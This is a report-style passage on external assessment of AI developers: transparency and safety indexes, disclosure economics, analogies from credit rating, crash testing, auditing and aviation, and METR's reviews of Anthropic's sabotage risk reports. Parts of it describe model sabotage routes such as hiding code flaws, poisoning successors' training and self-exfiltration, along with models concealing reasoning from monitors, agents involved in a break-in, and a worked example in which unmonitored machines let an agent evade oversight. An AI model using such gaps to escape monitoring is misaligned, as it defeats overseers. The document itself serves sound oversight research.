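| Companies that wrote their own report | Not asked | 14 of 19 | 7 of 23 |
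| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

The fall of 17 points overstates the change, because the researchers had rewritten the test. Only nine indicators stayed the same and 55 were new. Several became stricter. For example, a company could no longer earn a point by stating that its language model was capable of "text generation". The 2025 edition also added companies that scored badly, such as xAI and Midjourney, with 14 points each.

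Even so, disclosure probably did fall. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but did not for its 2025 model. On the same revised test, Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, while Amazon lost only 2. The number of companies willing to write a report also halved, which is unrelated to how strictly the answers were marked.

The companies that declined gave various reasons. One did not consider itself an AI developer, one was too busy, and one thought this kind of transparency inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses. The last reason is odd, since the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all focus on business customers. More important for the method, Wan and colleagues scored only six of the 16 companies that sent no report. The other ten, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, received no score, so they faced no penalty for refusing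 to take part. A rater that wants to discourage refusals has to score the companies that refuse.

The rater also has to search well, because a document it fails to find looks the same as one that doesn't exist. For the six companies without reports, the researchers ran an AI agent alongside their own search. For each company, the agent found additional information on an average of 13 indicators, but on an average of 8 it missed information the researchers had found. People had to check its results because some of the material it returned only looked relevant. All 13 companies could then respond to their draft scores. On average, they clarified, corrected or updated 18.9 indicators and gained 9.7 points. A developer that never replies might therefore score several points lower than an equally open one that does.

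### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, first published its *AI Safety Index* in November 2024. The index assesses how responsibly developers behave, a much broader subject than what they disclose. The fourth edition (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

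The institute gathers public documents, news reports and results from safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for models. It also emails each company a 35-question survey on matters companies seldom publish, such as whistleblowing rules and the terms on which outsiders test models. A panel of seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then awards grades from A to F. The experts judge against absolute standards, so in principle every company could pass. Each expert grades only the domains within their expertise and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the grades to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averages them.

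The table compares the overall scores with those in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the summer edition of that year.

| Developer | Score, summer 2025 | Score, summer 2026 | Answered survey, 2025 | Answered survey, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | No | Yes |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | No | Yes |
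| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | 0.87 | Not rated | No |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 | Not rated | No |

Three of seven companies answered the survey in summer 2025. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that five of eight answered for the winter edition. In summer 2026 the number was still five, out of nine companies.

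The table does not prove that answering raises a company's score. Anthropic had the highest score in 2025 without answering, and the three companies that started answering gained 0.18 points on average, slightly less than the 0.22 gained by the two that had answered all along. xAI's score nearly halved when it stopped answering, but the reviewers had other reasons to mark it down. They cited reports that its Grok model had mass-produced sexual images of children, and found large gaps in its tests for dangerous capabilities.

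The trend also depends on the starting point. Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, the institute lowered the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek and raised only Meta's. OpenAI's downgrade is uncertain because the 2026 report gives it a C in the table and a C+ in the text. Over the same period, the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one panel member.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published more detailed safety policies before the summer 2026 edition. Future of Life Institute notes that legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were approaching, so the ratings may have contributed little to this change. The reviewers also found that the new policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if the companies' models approached certain danger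 limits.

### Why silence can be costly

Both indexes rely on embarrassment to some extent. Future of Life Institute openly aims to create "reputational pressure". Economic theory offers a stronger reason for developers to disclose. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed it in separate 1981 papers, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and *Good News and Bad News*. If customers know that a seller knows the quality of its product and could prove it, they will be suspicious if it stays silent. The best seller therefore discloses. This lowers the average quality of those still silent, which gives the next best a reason to disclose, and so on. If disclosure is free, only the worst seller has nothing to gain from it.

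Disclosure has a cost for AI developers. Suppose five developers have quality 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and disclosure costs each of them 1.5. Customers value a developer at its true quality if it discloses, and at the average quality of the silent developers if it does not.

| Qualities still silent | Value of staying silent | Value of disclosing, for the best of them | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 6 | 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 | Discloses |
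| 8, 6, 4, 2 | 5 | 8 − 1.5 = 6.5 | Discloses |
| 6, 4, 2 | 4 | 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 | Discloses |
| 4, 2 | 3 | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 | Stays silent |

The top three developers disclose in turn, and the last two stay silent. The worst developer benefits because customers value it at 3, although its quality is only 2.

A rater can get more developers to disclose by lowering the cost of disclosure. If a standard form cut the cost below 1, the fourth developer would also disclose. The rater could instead change what customers infer from silence. If customers valued any silent developer at 2, as if it were the worst, the fourth would disclose even at a cost of 1.5, because it would be left with 2.5 rather than 2. The Transparency Index goes further and gives no points for silence. If customers also valued silent developers at zero, even the worst developer would disclose, because it would be left with 0.5 rather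 than nothing.

### Where the argument breaks down for AI

The example assumes that disclosure costs every developer the same, but at the frontier the best developer may have the most valuable secrets. Suppose its cost is 5 and everyone starts out silent again. It would be worth 5 if it disclosed and 6 if it didn't, so it stays silent. The second developer still discloses, because it would be worth 6.5 rather than 6. That leaves qualities 10, 6, 4 and 2 in the silent group, with an average of 5.5. The third developer would be worth only 4.5 if it disclosed, so the leader's effect on the average now keeps it and the developers below it silent too.

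Leading developers disclose little about their training data. In the 2025 Transparency Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 of the 34 points for the resources that go into a model. European law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found no summaries from the leading developers in March 2026. They could rate only five summaries, mostly from small or open-source projects, and four of those passed. Developers probably withhold this information more because of copyright lawsuits and competition than because their data is poor, so a customer who treated silence as a sign of bad data could be wrong.

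Customers also have to notice when a developer withholds information, and react to it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which people were not suspicious enough of withheld information, and those with bad news took advantage by withholding it. Buyers of AI have a further reason not to react, because much of the danger falls on other people. A software company that uses a model to write code does not suffer most of the harm if the same model helps somebody else make a weapon, so it may happily pay more for a more capable model from a less open developer.

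The argument also assumes that developers know their own quality and can prove it. Safety tests are still unreliable, so a developer may have nothing to report, either because it ran no tests or because nobody can interpret the results. What it does report may be false. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation. If a developer of quality 4 can claim to be an 8 without risk, readers can learn nothing from its disclosure or from an honest rival's.

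The evidence so far looks little like the chain of disclosures in the theory. Scores in the latest Transparency Index range from 14 to 95. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, attributes this spread mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, and identifies no strong industry-wide incentive. The five rated members of the Frontier Model Forum all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, ratings can get a low-scoring company that cares about its reputation to disclose more, but won't get the leaders to disclose much more than they already do.

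### Unsolicited credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, have faced the same problem for decades. Usually the borrower pays for its rating and shows the agency private information. But agencies also rate some borrowers that didn't ask for a rating, relying mostly on public accounts.

These unsolicited ratings tend to be lower than requested ones. Poon (2003), in *Are Unsolicited Credit Ratings Biased Downward?*, studied Standard & Poor's ratings of 265 firms in 15 countries from 1998 to 2000. Firms that had not asked for a rating were financially weaker on average, but their ratings were lower than this explained. The agency might have been cautious because it had less information, or it might have been pressuring firms that would not pay. Either way, the ratings were not necessarily too low. Investors can check this over time, because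 if unsolicited ratings are too harsh, those borrowers will default less often than paying borrowers with the same grade. Nobody can check AI ratings this way yet, because there is no agreed record of failures to compare them with.

It is less clear whether such ratings lead borrowers to cooperate. In theory they should, since Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2014), in *The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings*, show in a mathematical model that the threat of a poor unsolicited rating lets an agency charge higher fees. The unsolicited ratings in their model are still fair, and are lower only because borrowers with good prospects all choose to pay. The best-known real case suggests that this pressure can hurt a borrower and still fail. *The Washington Post* reported in 2004 that Moody's had rated the German reinsurer Hannover Re, which was already paying two other agencies and declined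 to pay Moody's as well. In 2003 Moody's cut Hannover Re's debt to junk status, and the company's shares fell by about 10 per cent. A few such cases are not enough to show how often borrowers give in.

Current raters of AI developers avoid the worst of this suspicion because they do not sell ratings to the companies they grade. They would lose that advantage if they offered paid ratings, done with the company's cooperation, alongside the free ones, and companies that pay can shop around for a more lenient rater. They may also have some legal protection, at least in the United States. When a Colorado school district sued Moody's over an unsolicited comment on its bonds, a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the comment was protected opinion.

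### Euro NCAP's first crash tests

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) shows how much a rating can achieve when the rater can test the product. It was supported by governments, motoring organisations and consumer groups, and published its first results, for seven small cars, in February 1997. In the frontal test, each car hit a deformable barrier at 64 kilometres per hour, 8 kilometres per hour faster than the test European law was about to require. None of the seven earned the maximum four stars for occupant protection, and the Rover 100, an ageing design, earned one.

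Euro NCAP says manufacturers attacked its tests as so severe that no car could earn four stars. The Volvo S40 earned four stars five months later. Rover stopped making its 100 model within about a year. Other manufacturers redesigned their cars with the tests in mind, and some later sponsored tests of their own models. Euro NCAP later extended the scale, and by 2001 the Renault Laguna had earned five stars.

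The star ratings also corresponded to injury risk in real crashes. *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (Lie and Tingvall, 2002) compared cars that had collided with each other in Sweden. The risk of serious or fatal injury was about 30 per cent lower in cars with three or four stars than in cars with two stars or no rating.

Euro NCAP is an encouraging precedent for rating without permission, but a poor one for rating from documents. It didn't need manufacturers' permission because it could test cars that anyone could buy, and decades of injury research had shown which forces break a bone. A manufacturer had to change the car to gain a star, while an AI developer can gain several points on the Transparency Index by publishing a document. The closest AI equivalent to a crash test, black-box testing of a public model, misses whatever a developer uses only internally.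 Car makers also had a simple reason to respond to their ratings, because car buyers worry about their own injuries.

### What the grades measure

These ratings are not certificates. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned its readers, many of whom buy software for businesses, that the index does not certify how safely individual models perform in production. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, admits that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. For example, it cannot judge how much a developer spends on protecting its model weights, because developers rarely publish this.

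The reviewers disagree on how to treat missing information. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate on whistleblowing, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers. The lack of reports could mean that employees are free to speak or that they are too frightened to.

Ratings can also reward paperwork. Companies that wrote their own reports and argued longer with the researchers did considerably better on the Transparency Index, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that effort has a large influence on the scores. On the Safety Index, four companies with no safety framework of their own gained some credit for signing general commitments. A developer could therefore score higher by assigning staff to write policies than by assigning them to work on security.

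The Transparency Index responds that it measures openness and does not claim to measure safety, and that it has made it harder to earn points with empty answers. To earn a point for a reproducible evaluation, a company now has to publish the code and prompts. Anyone can also check the index. Two researchers score every indicator separately, and in 2025 they agreed 89 per cent of the time. The index awards points for disclosure whether the news is good or bad, so an honest developer loses no points by reporting an awkward result.

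The Future of Life Institute's Safety Index lets expert reviewers discount a company's written policies. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well on paper, but reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it. Benchmark results and reported harms also count, so a well-written policy cannot earn a high grade by itself. This probably brings the index closer to what customers want to know. But developers find its grades harder to challenge, because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential and reviewers use different weights. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement, organised by the institute itself, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A developer might reasonably object that this measures agreement with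 the institute.

A rating based on public information is most useful for finding the worst gaps and showing assessors what to ask about next. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI disclosed in its survey response that outsiders finished testing a model only after employees had used it widely inside the company. That matters even if every public document was accurate, and an assessor with access can now ask when each happened.

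## Checking a developer's own claims before a common standard exists

A developer has often already made some statement about how much of its AI agents' misbehaviour its monitoring software catches. An assessor can test that statement without any standard, whereas outsiders would struggle to decide how much the software ought to catch. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true and "evaluation" for measuring what a system or company is like. A full audit in their sense includes both, but verification can begin earlier.

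Checking a developer's own claims eases the worries on both sides of the deadlock. The developer wrote the claim, so it knows what the assessor will judge it against. The assessor only has to report whether the claim is correct, and doesn't have to defend a threshold it had no good way of choosing. Readers then decide whether what the developer claimed is good enough. The obvious weakness is that a developer can make true claims about things that hardly matter.

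### How a safety case supplies the claims

A safety case helps with this weakness because it ties each claim to a conclusion that people care about. The case starts with one main claim, for example that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a stated use. The developer lists the ways this claim could be false and argues that each is unlikely, breaking the argument down until every branch ends in evidence such as a test result or a set of records. An assessor can then check each branch, and whether the main claim would follow if all the branches were true.

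Anthropic published a document of this kind in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding flaws in code, poisoning the training data of its successors, or copying itself out of the company. They made three general arguments against all nine. Claude Opus 4, the main model, was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

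An assessor can use this structure to decide where to focus. If the first general claim were wrong, several of the nine routes would become more plausible, whereas an error about one route might change little. METR, which reviewed the report, still wanted Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion.

### One claim from wording to opinion

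Suppose a developer's safety case includes the claim that "our monitoring reliably catches harmful actions by our internal agents". Nobody can test this claim because it doesn't define "reliably" or "harmful". After some discussion, the developer restates it: "In September, version 3 of our monitor read every session of our internal coding agents, and it flags at least 90 per cent of attempts to use a password or key that the agent was not given."

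Small differences in wording can determine whether a developer's claim passes a check. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic amended it to clarify that staff had tested attacks on one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. An assessor could have confirmed the narrower statement and rejected the broader one on the same evidence.

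The assessor next asks for a list of sessions from the software that schedules the agents' work, to check that the monitor read every session. The monitor's own records would not include any session it missed. The assessor also asks for the developer's earlier tests and a log of changes made to the monitor during September.

The scheduling software lists 40,000 sessions, but the monitor read only 38,800. The other 1,200 ran on machines that nobody had connected to the monitor. To test the second half of the claim, the assessor stages 200 attempts of its own design without warning the team that runs the monitor. The monitor flags 188 of them, or 94 per cent. The assessor calculates that a monitor that catches exactly 90 per cent would do at least this well by luck about 3 times in 100, so the result is reasonable support for the claim. If the developer had claimed 95 per cent, the same result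 would have neither confirmed nor refuted it.

The opinion therefore accepts that the monitor flags at least 90 per cent of attempts like those the assessor staged, but rejects the claim that it covers every session, because it missed 3 per cent of them entirely. If real attempts were spread evenly over all sessions, the monitor would catch about 91 per cent of them (0.97 × 0.94). An agent that knew about the unconnected machines could use them to avoid the monitor altogether.

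The assessor also has to state the limits of its opinion. People designed the staged attempts, and a model's own attempts may be harder to spot. The assessor did not check whether anyone acted on the alerts, and it tested only one kind of harmful action. The opinion applies only to version 3. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to come with conditions like these, and to lapse automatically when the conditions no longer hold.

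Banks and governments now have a tested figure of 90 per cent and a description of how the assessor obtained it. The opinion does not imply that 90 per cent is enough, and a bank might find it acceptable when a government does not. A committee that later drafts a standard can use the figure and the description as a starting point.

### Criteria made for one engagement

Accountants often give opinions on subjects that have no agreed rules, such as a company's report on its environmental record. They usually follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial accounts. It allows criteria from laws or recognised expert bodies, as well as criteria developed for a single engagement.

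Criteria of either kind must have five qualities. They must be relevant to readers' decisions, and complete enough to include anything likely to affect those decisions. They must be reliable, so that different practitioners would reach similar results in similar circumstances. They must also be neutral and understandable. Readers must be able to see the criteria. An accountant cannot use specially developed criteria if the result would mislead readers. ISAE 3000 also considers it desirable for the readers, or whoever commissioned the work, to acknowledge that the criteria suit their purpose. If the criteria serve only a specific purpose, the accountant must warn readers of this in the report.

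The natural source of such criteria in AI is a developer's frontier safety framework, its policy on which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks are public and mostly understandable. They are relevant to a government worried about biological weapons, but less so to a hospital worried about wrong medical answers. Reliability is a bigger problem. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes developers' commitments as often relatively vague, short on justification, and explicitly preliminary. Karnofsky, who later co-wrote Anthropic's pilot report, defended this approach on the grounds that a company can learn quickly by trying out a rough policy and improving it. That may be true, but two competent assessors could still disagree about whether a developer had followed a rough policy. Neutrality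 is also doubtful, since the developer writes the framework and can change it.

A whole framework would therefore probably fail as criteria for an ISAE 3000 opinion, but some of its commitments would pass. A promise to run a named test before every release is precise enough, while a promise to have "appropriate" safeguards is too vague unless the assessor and developer first agree in writing what it means and publish their interpretation. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence at the end of 2025 that existing assurance covered compliance with these frameworks, so there is plenty of room for such work.

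If nobody can agree on suitable criteria, accountants can offer a more modest service called an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The client and the accountant agree on a list of procedures, and the accountant carries them out and reports the findings without giving an opinion. In the monitoring example, the accountant would report that 1,200 sessions were missing from the monitor's records and that the monitor flagged 188 of 200 staged attempts, but not whether the claim was true. This might suit a first engagement between a developer and an assessor that barely know each other, because neither has to defend a threshold. But readers have to judge for themselves whether the procedures were the right ones, which few customers could do.

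### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The fullest public examples of claim-checking in frontier AI are METR's reviews of Anthropic. In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft of its pilot report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also shared a critique by its own stress-testing team, samples from its tests of Opus 4's behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that the model had not crossed a higher danger threshold.

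METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions it wanted to rely on, and asked whether the company could confirm each one. Some of the assumptions concerned the step-by-step reasoning that the model writes before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and a monitor that reads the reasoning will not detect them. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The company seems to have made an honest mistake about its own training, and might not have discovered it without the follow-up question.

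METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had managed only one interview by the time it wrote the review. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind each model. Its main disagreement was with the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning. METR thought the model might conceal bad intentions, or recognise that it was being tested, without having to reason about it in writing. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low.

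Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR found them small, clearly marked, and justified by the risk of misuse or by commercial sensitivity. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a description of some of the information it had removed. Readers therefore know that an outsider has read the missing passages and does not think they conceal a problem.

Later reviews covered newer models and a second danger, that AI could take over and speed up research and development. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's case about sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) then assessed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR returned to the subject that autumn in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

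| Published | Subject | Non-public evidence | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal critique, test samples, written answers, one formal interview | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible; uncertain about one of four main claims |
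| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Additional internal material | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
| November 2026 | Automated research, as of July 2026 | Private version of the report, extensive internal data, staff interviews | Agreed that the risk was low; thought it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold |

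In March, METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR also objected to a survey that Anthropic had used to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. In May, METR again objected to the use of survey results, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

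METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusions in both cases, but partly for its own reasons. In March, it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. In May, it said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report's evidence. A review of an unreleased model could not draw on weeks of public use, so the same method would give weaker assurance when a developer is deciding whether to release the model. The May review also shows why an opinion needs separate verdicts on whether the claim is true and whether the developer has shown it, since a certificate that recorded only METR's agreement would have omitted the second.

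The November review compared a public claim with a private version of the same document. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible as worded, but more reassuring than the private version. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported METR's conclusion that the public report understated the acceleration.

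The threshold was open to interpretation. In its review, METR called it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold, while METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that they appeared to have crossed it already (quoted by the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). These judgements are close, but a certifier would have to choose one, and reliable criteria should prevent this kind of disagreement.

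Anthropic has gradually given up some control over what METR publishes. In March 2026 it could still veto a review altogether. It had the same right over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a brief review of another part of the August report, but made no redactions. For the November review, Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed. Anthropic redacted a considerable amount. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others to speed up too.

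These reviews suggest that the method can work, but they are weaker evidence that it will work everywhere, because they involve one assessor and one developer that volunteered. A company with more to hide might have answered the checklist less carefully or refused to answer it. METR takes no payment from developers, although NDTV notes that developers give it access to, and free use of, their models.

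### Company audits before accounting rules

American company audits began in much the same way. In the early 1930s companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange used many different accounting methods, and investors often could not tell which ones a company used. In September 1932 a committee of the American Institute of Accountants wrote to the Exchange with a proposal. The institute published the correspondence in 1934 as *Audits of Corporate Accounts*.

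The committee considered a detailed set of rules for all companies and advised against it. It preferred to let each company choose its own methods within broad limits, provided the company disclosed them and applied them consistently from year to year. The auditor would then report whether the accounts were fair and followed accepted principles, consistently applied. Only five principles would bind every company, including a ban on counting profits not yet realised and a requirement to show separately any money owed by the company's own officers and employees.

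Congress made audits a legal duty when few accounting standards had been written. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies offering securities to the public to provide accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission, with power to require certified annual reports from listed companies. The American Institute of Accountants' committee on accounting procedure did not begin issuing its bulletins on specific accounting questions until 1939.

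The worst failure of those years, at the drug company McKesson & Robbins, had little to do with missing accounting rules. In 1938 it emerged that the company had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in reported assets, including stock in warehouses that did not exist. Its auditors had followed the normal practice, which did not require them to inspect the stock or ask customers to confirm what they owed. The institute changed that practice the following year. An AI assessor that relies on a developer's own records could make the same mistake, which is why the assessor in the monitoring example took its list of sessions from a separate system.

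The comparison is encouraging because auditors worked for years with five shared principles and each company's stated methods before detailed rules existed. But they could already count cash and check invoices, while AI assessors still disagree about whether their tests work. Companies also had a strong reason to be careful about their claims, because they faced legal penalties for publishing false accounts.

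### Aircraft features that no rule covers

Aviation authorities sometimes write criteria for a single product. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs against detailed rules. When those rules do not adequately cover a novel feature of a design, section 21.16 of its regulations requires the agency to issue special conditions for that design. These must contain the safety standards the agency finds necessary to make the aircraft as safe as the existing rules would. The FAA normally publishes a draft for comment, and the manufacturer must show that the design meets the final conditions, as with any other rule.

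In 2007 the FAA issued special conditions for the large lithium-ion batteries in the Boeing 787. Among other things, the design had to prevent a runaway rise in temperature or pressure. Boeing estimated that a battery cell would vent hot gas about once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 two batteries failed within ten days of each other, when the whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours, and the FAA grounded the American aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the first failure, found that Boeing had not designed for the worst effects of a short circuit inside a cell, and that the FAA had not noticed. The special conditions had identified the right danger, but the FAA accepted weak evidence that Boeing had dealt with it.

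Special conditions have one large advantage over claim-checking, because the authority chooses the criteria and the applicant cannot avoid a hard question by making no claim about it. But they would be difficult to copy in AI. The FAA can ask for equivalent safety because thousands of existing rules define how safe an aircraft should be, and AI has no such reference level. An AI regulator could use the previous model as the reference and ask the developer to show that the new one is no more dangerous. Anthropic relied on an argument like this when it pointed out how similar Opus 4.6 was to Opus 4.5. METR was not convinced, because it thought the changes in scale and training were too large for the older model's good behaviour to give much assurance about the new one.

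### When a developer claims too little

The main objection to claim-checking is that a developer can pass by claiming very little. It could say only that it tested a model's hacking ability, without giving the result, and an assessor would have to confirm that this was true. Verification might even make the problem worse, because a failed claim is embarrassing and a cautious lawyer would therefore delete the more ambitious claims.

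Developers sometimes make unflattering claims about themselves. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to a blog analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also disclosed that one of its safety filters had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. But certification should not depend on this kind of candour.

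One remedy is for the assessor to write some of the claims. METR did this with a checklist in its 2025 review, and had used a similar one for OpenAI's GPT-5. One item asks the developer to confirm that it has not withheld other information that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be. A developer would find this item hard to evade without lying or refusing to answer. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, which was the weakness of the 2025 review. Future agreements could at least let the assessor publish a list of the items that a developer declined to confirm.

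Another remedy is to set the top claim of the safety case and let the developer choose only how to argue for it. A customer or regulator might require every case to conclude that the risk of catastrophe from a model is very low, including from the company's own use of it. If the developer then leaves out an awkward subject, the assessor will find a gap in the argument. METR found such a gap in the case for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had argued that its assessment would also hold for similar future models. METR pointed out that this depended on no other major AI developer using Claude on a large scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and wanted Anthropic to state that assumption as a claim. Setting the top claim is probably the most useful of the remedies, since it requires agreement on only one sentence and leaves the technical thresholds open.

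Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to define their own measures and criteria, and to change the scope of an audit as problems emerge. This would prevent evasion most effectively, but it brings back the original difficulty that auditors must know enough about the systems to choose good criteria. Their approach makes more sense after an assessor has checked a few developers' claims.

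Assessors can also examine several developers at once, which makes it easier to notice when one has not made a claim that its rivals have. METR tried something close to this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of how several companies use AI internally. The participating companies had no right to approve the report, but METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

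## Opening access in stages: pilots and embedded assessments

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it depended largely on the documents and answers the company gave it. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer and can look for evidence themselves. Charnock and colleagues say these outsiders should have roughly the same access as an employee doing similar risk assessments, or as a senior researcher in alignment (the work of making models behave as their developers intend). Developers have moved towards this in stages, and each stage has given both sides some experience of working together before they risk more.

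### From remote tests to work on site

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. The testers used their own methods, and for GPT-5 they examined abilities such as hacking and planning laboratory work. METR got more access for its Frontier Risk Report in early 2026. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to a wide range of unpublished information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, and the companies decided which non-public facts the public report could include.

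During three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found some weaknesses in the monitoring that remote testing would probably have missed. Charnock and colleagues quote METR's remark that these would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is probably the best evidence so far for having evaluators work on site. But it comes from one person who tested part of one system, under a one-off arrangement with only a tentative plan for a follow-up. METR also does not report testing what happened after the monitoring raised an alert, such as whether a reviewer saw it in time.

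In a larger and more awkward investigation at OpenAI that summer, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood had to work out what OpenAI's agents had done during the break-in at Hugging Face. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. Their AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000 in API credits, the charge for using AI models through a developer's interface. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, so they could not rerun events to test an explanation. They estimated that about 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Although the researchers were on site, they mostly studied records. Their presence still helped, because they could ask how OpenAI had put the datasets together and request better ones.

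Working on site also changes the developer's risks. A remote assessor needs credentials that pass over the internet, and a thief who obtained them might steal a model's weights or switch off its safety controls. On site, the developer can supply the laptops, log what the assessors do and check what leaves the building, which makes it less likely that somebody steals secrets from an assessor's computer. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in a similar way, in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. But people in an office overhear conversations and notice things outside their remit, so embedded assessors are more likely to leave with secrets in their memory.

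### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators whether or not other companies did the same. Charnock and colleagues report that he promised the evaluators "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of the company's own risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the idea in general terms, though Nadella warned against letting a few organisations control oversight.

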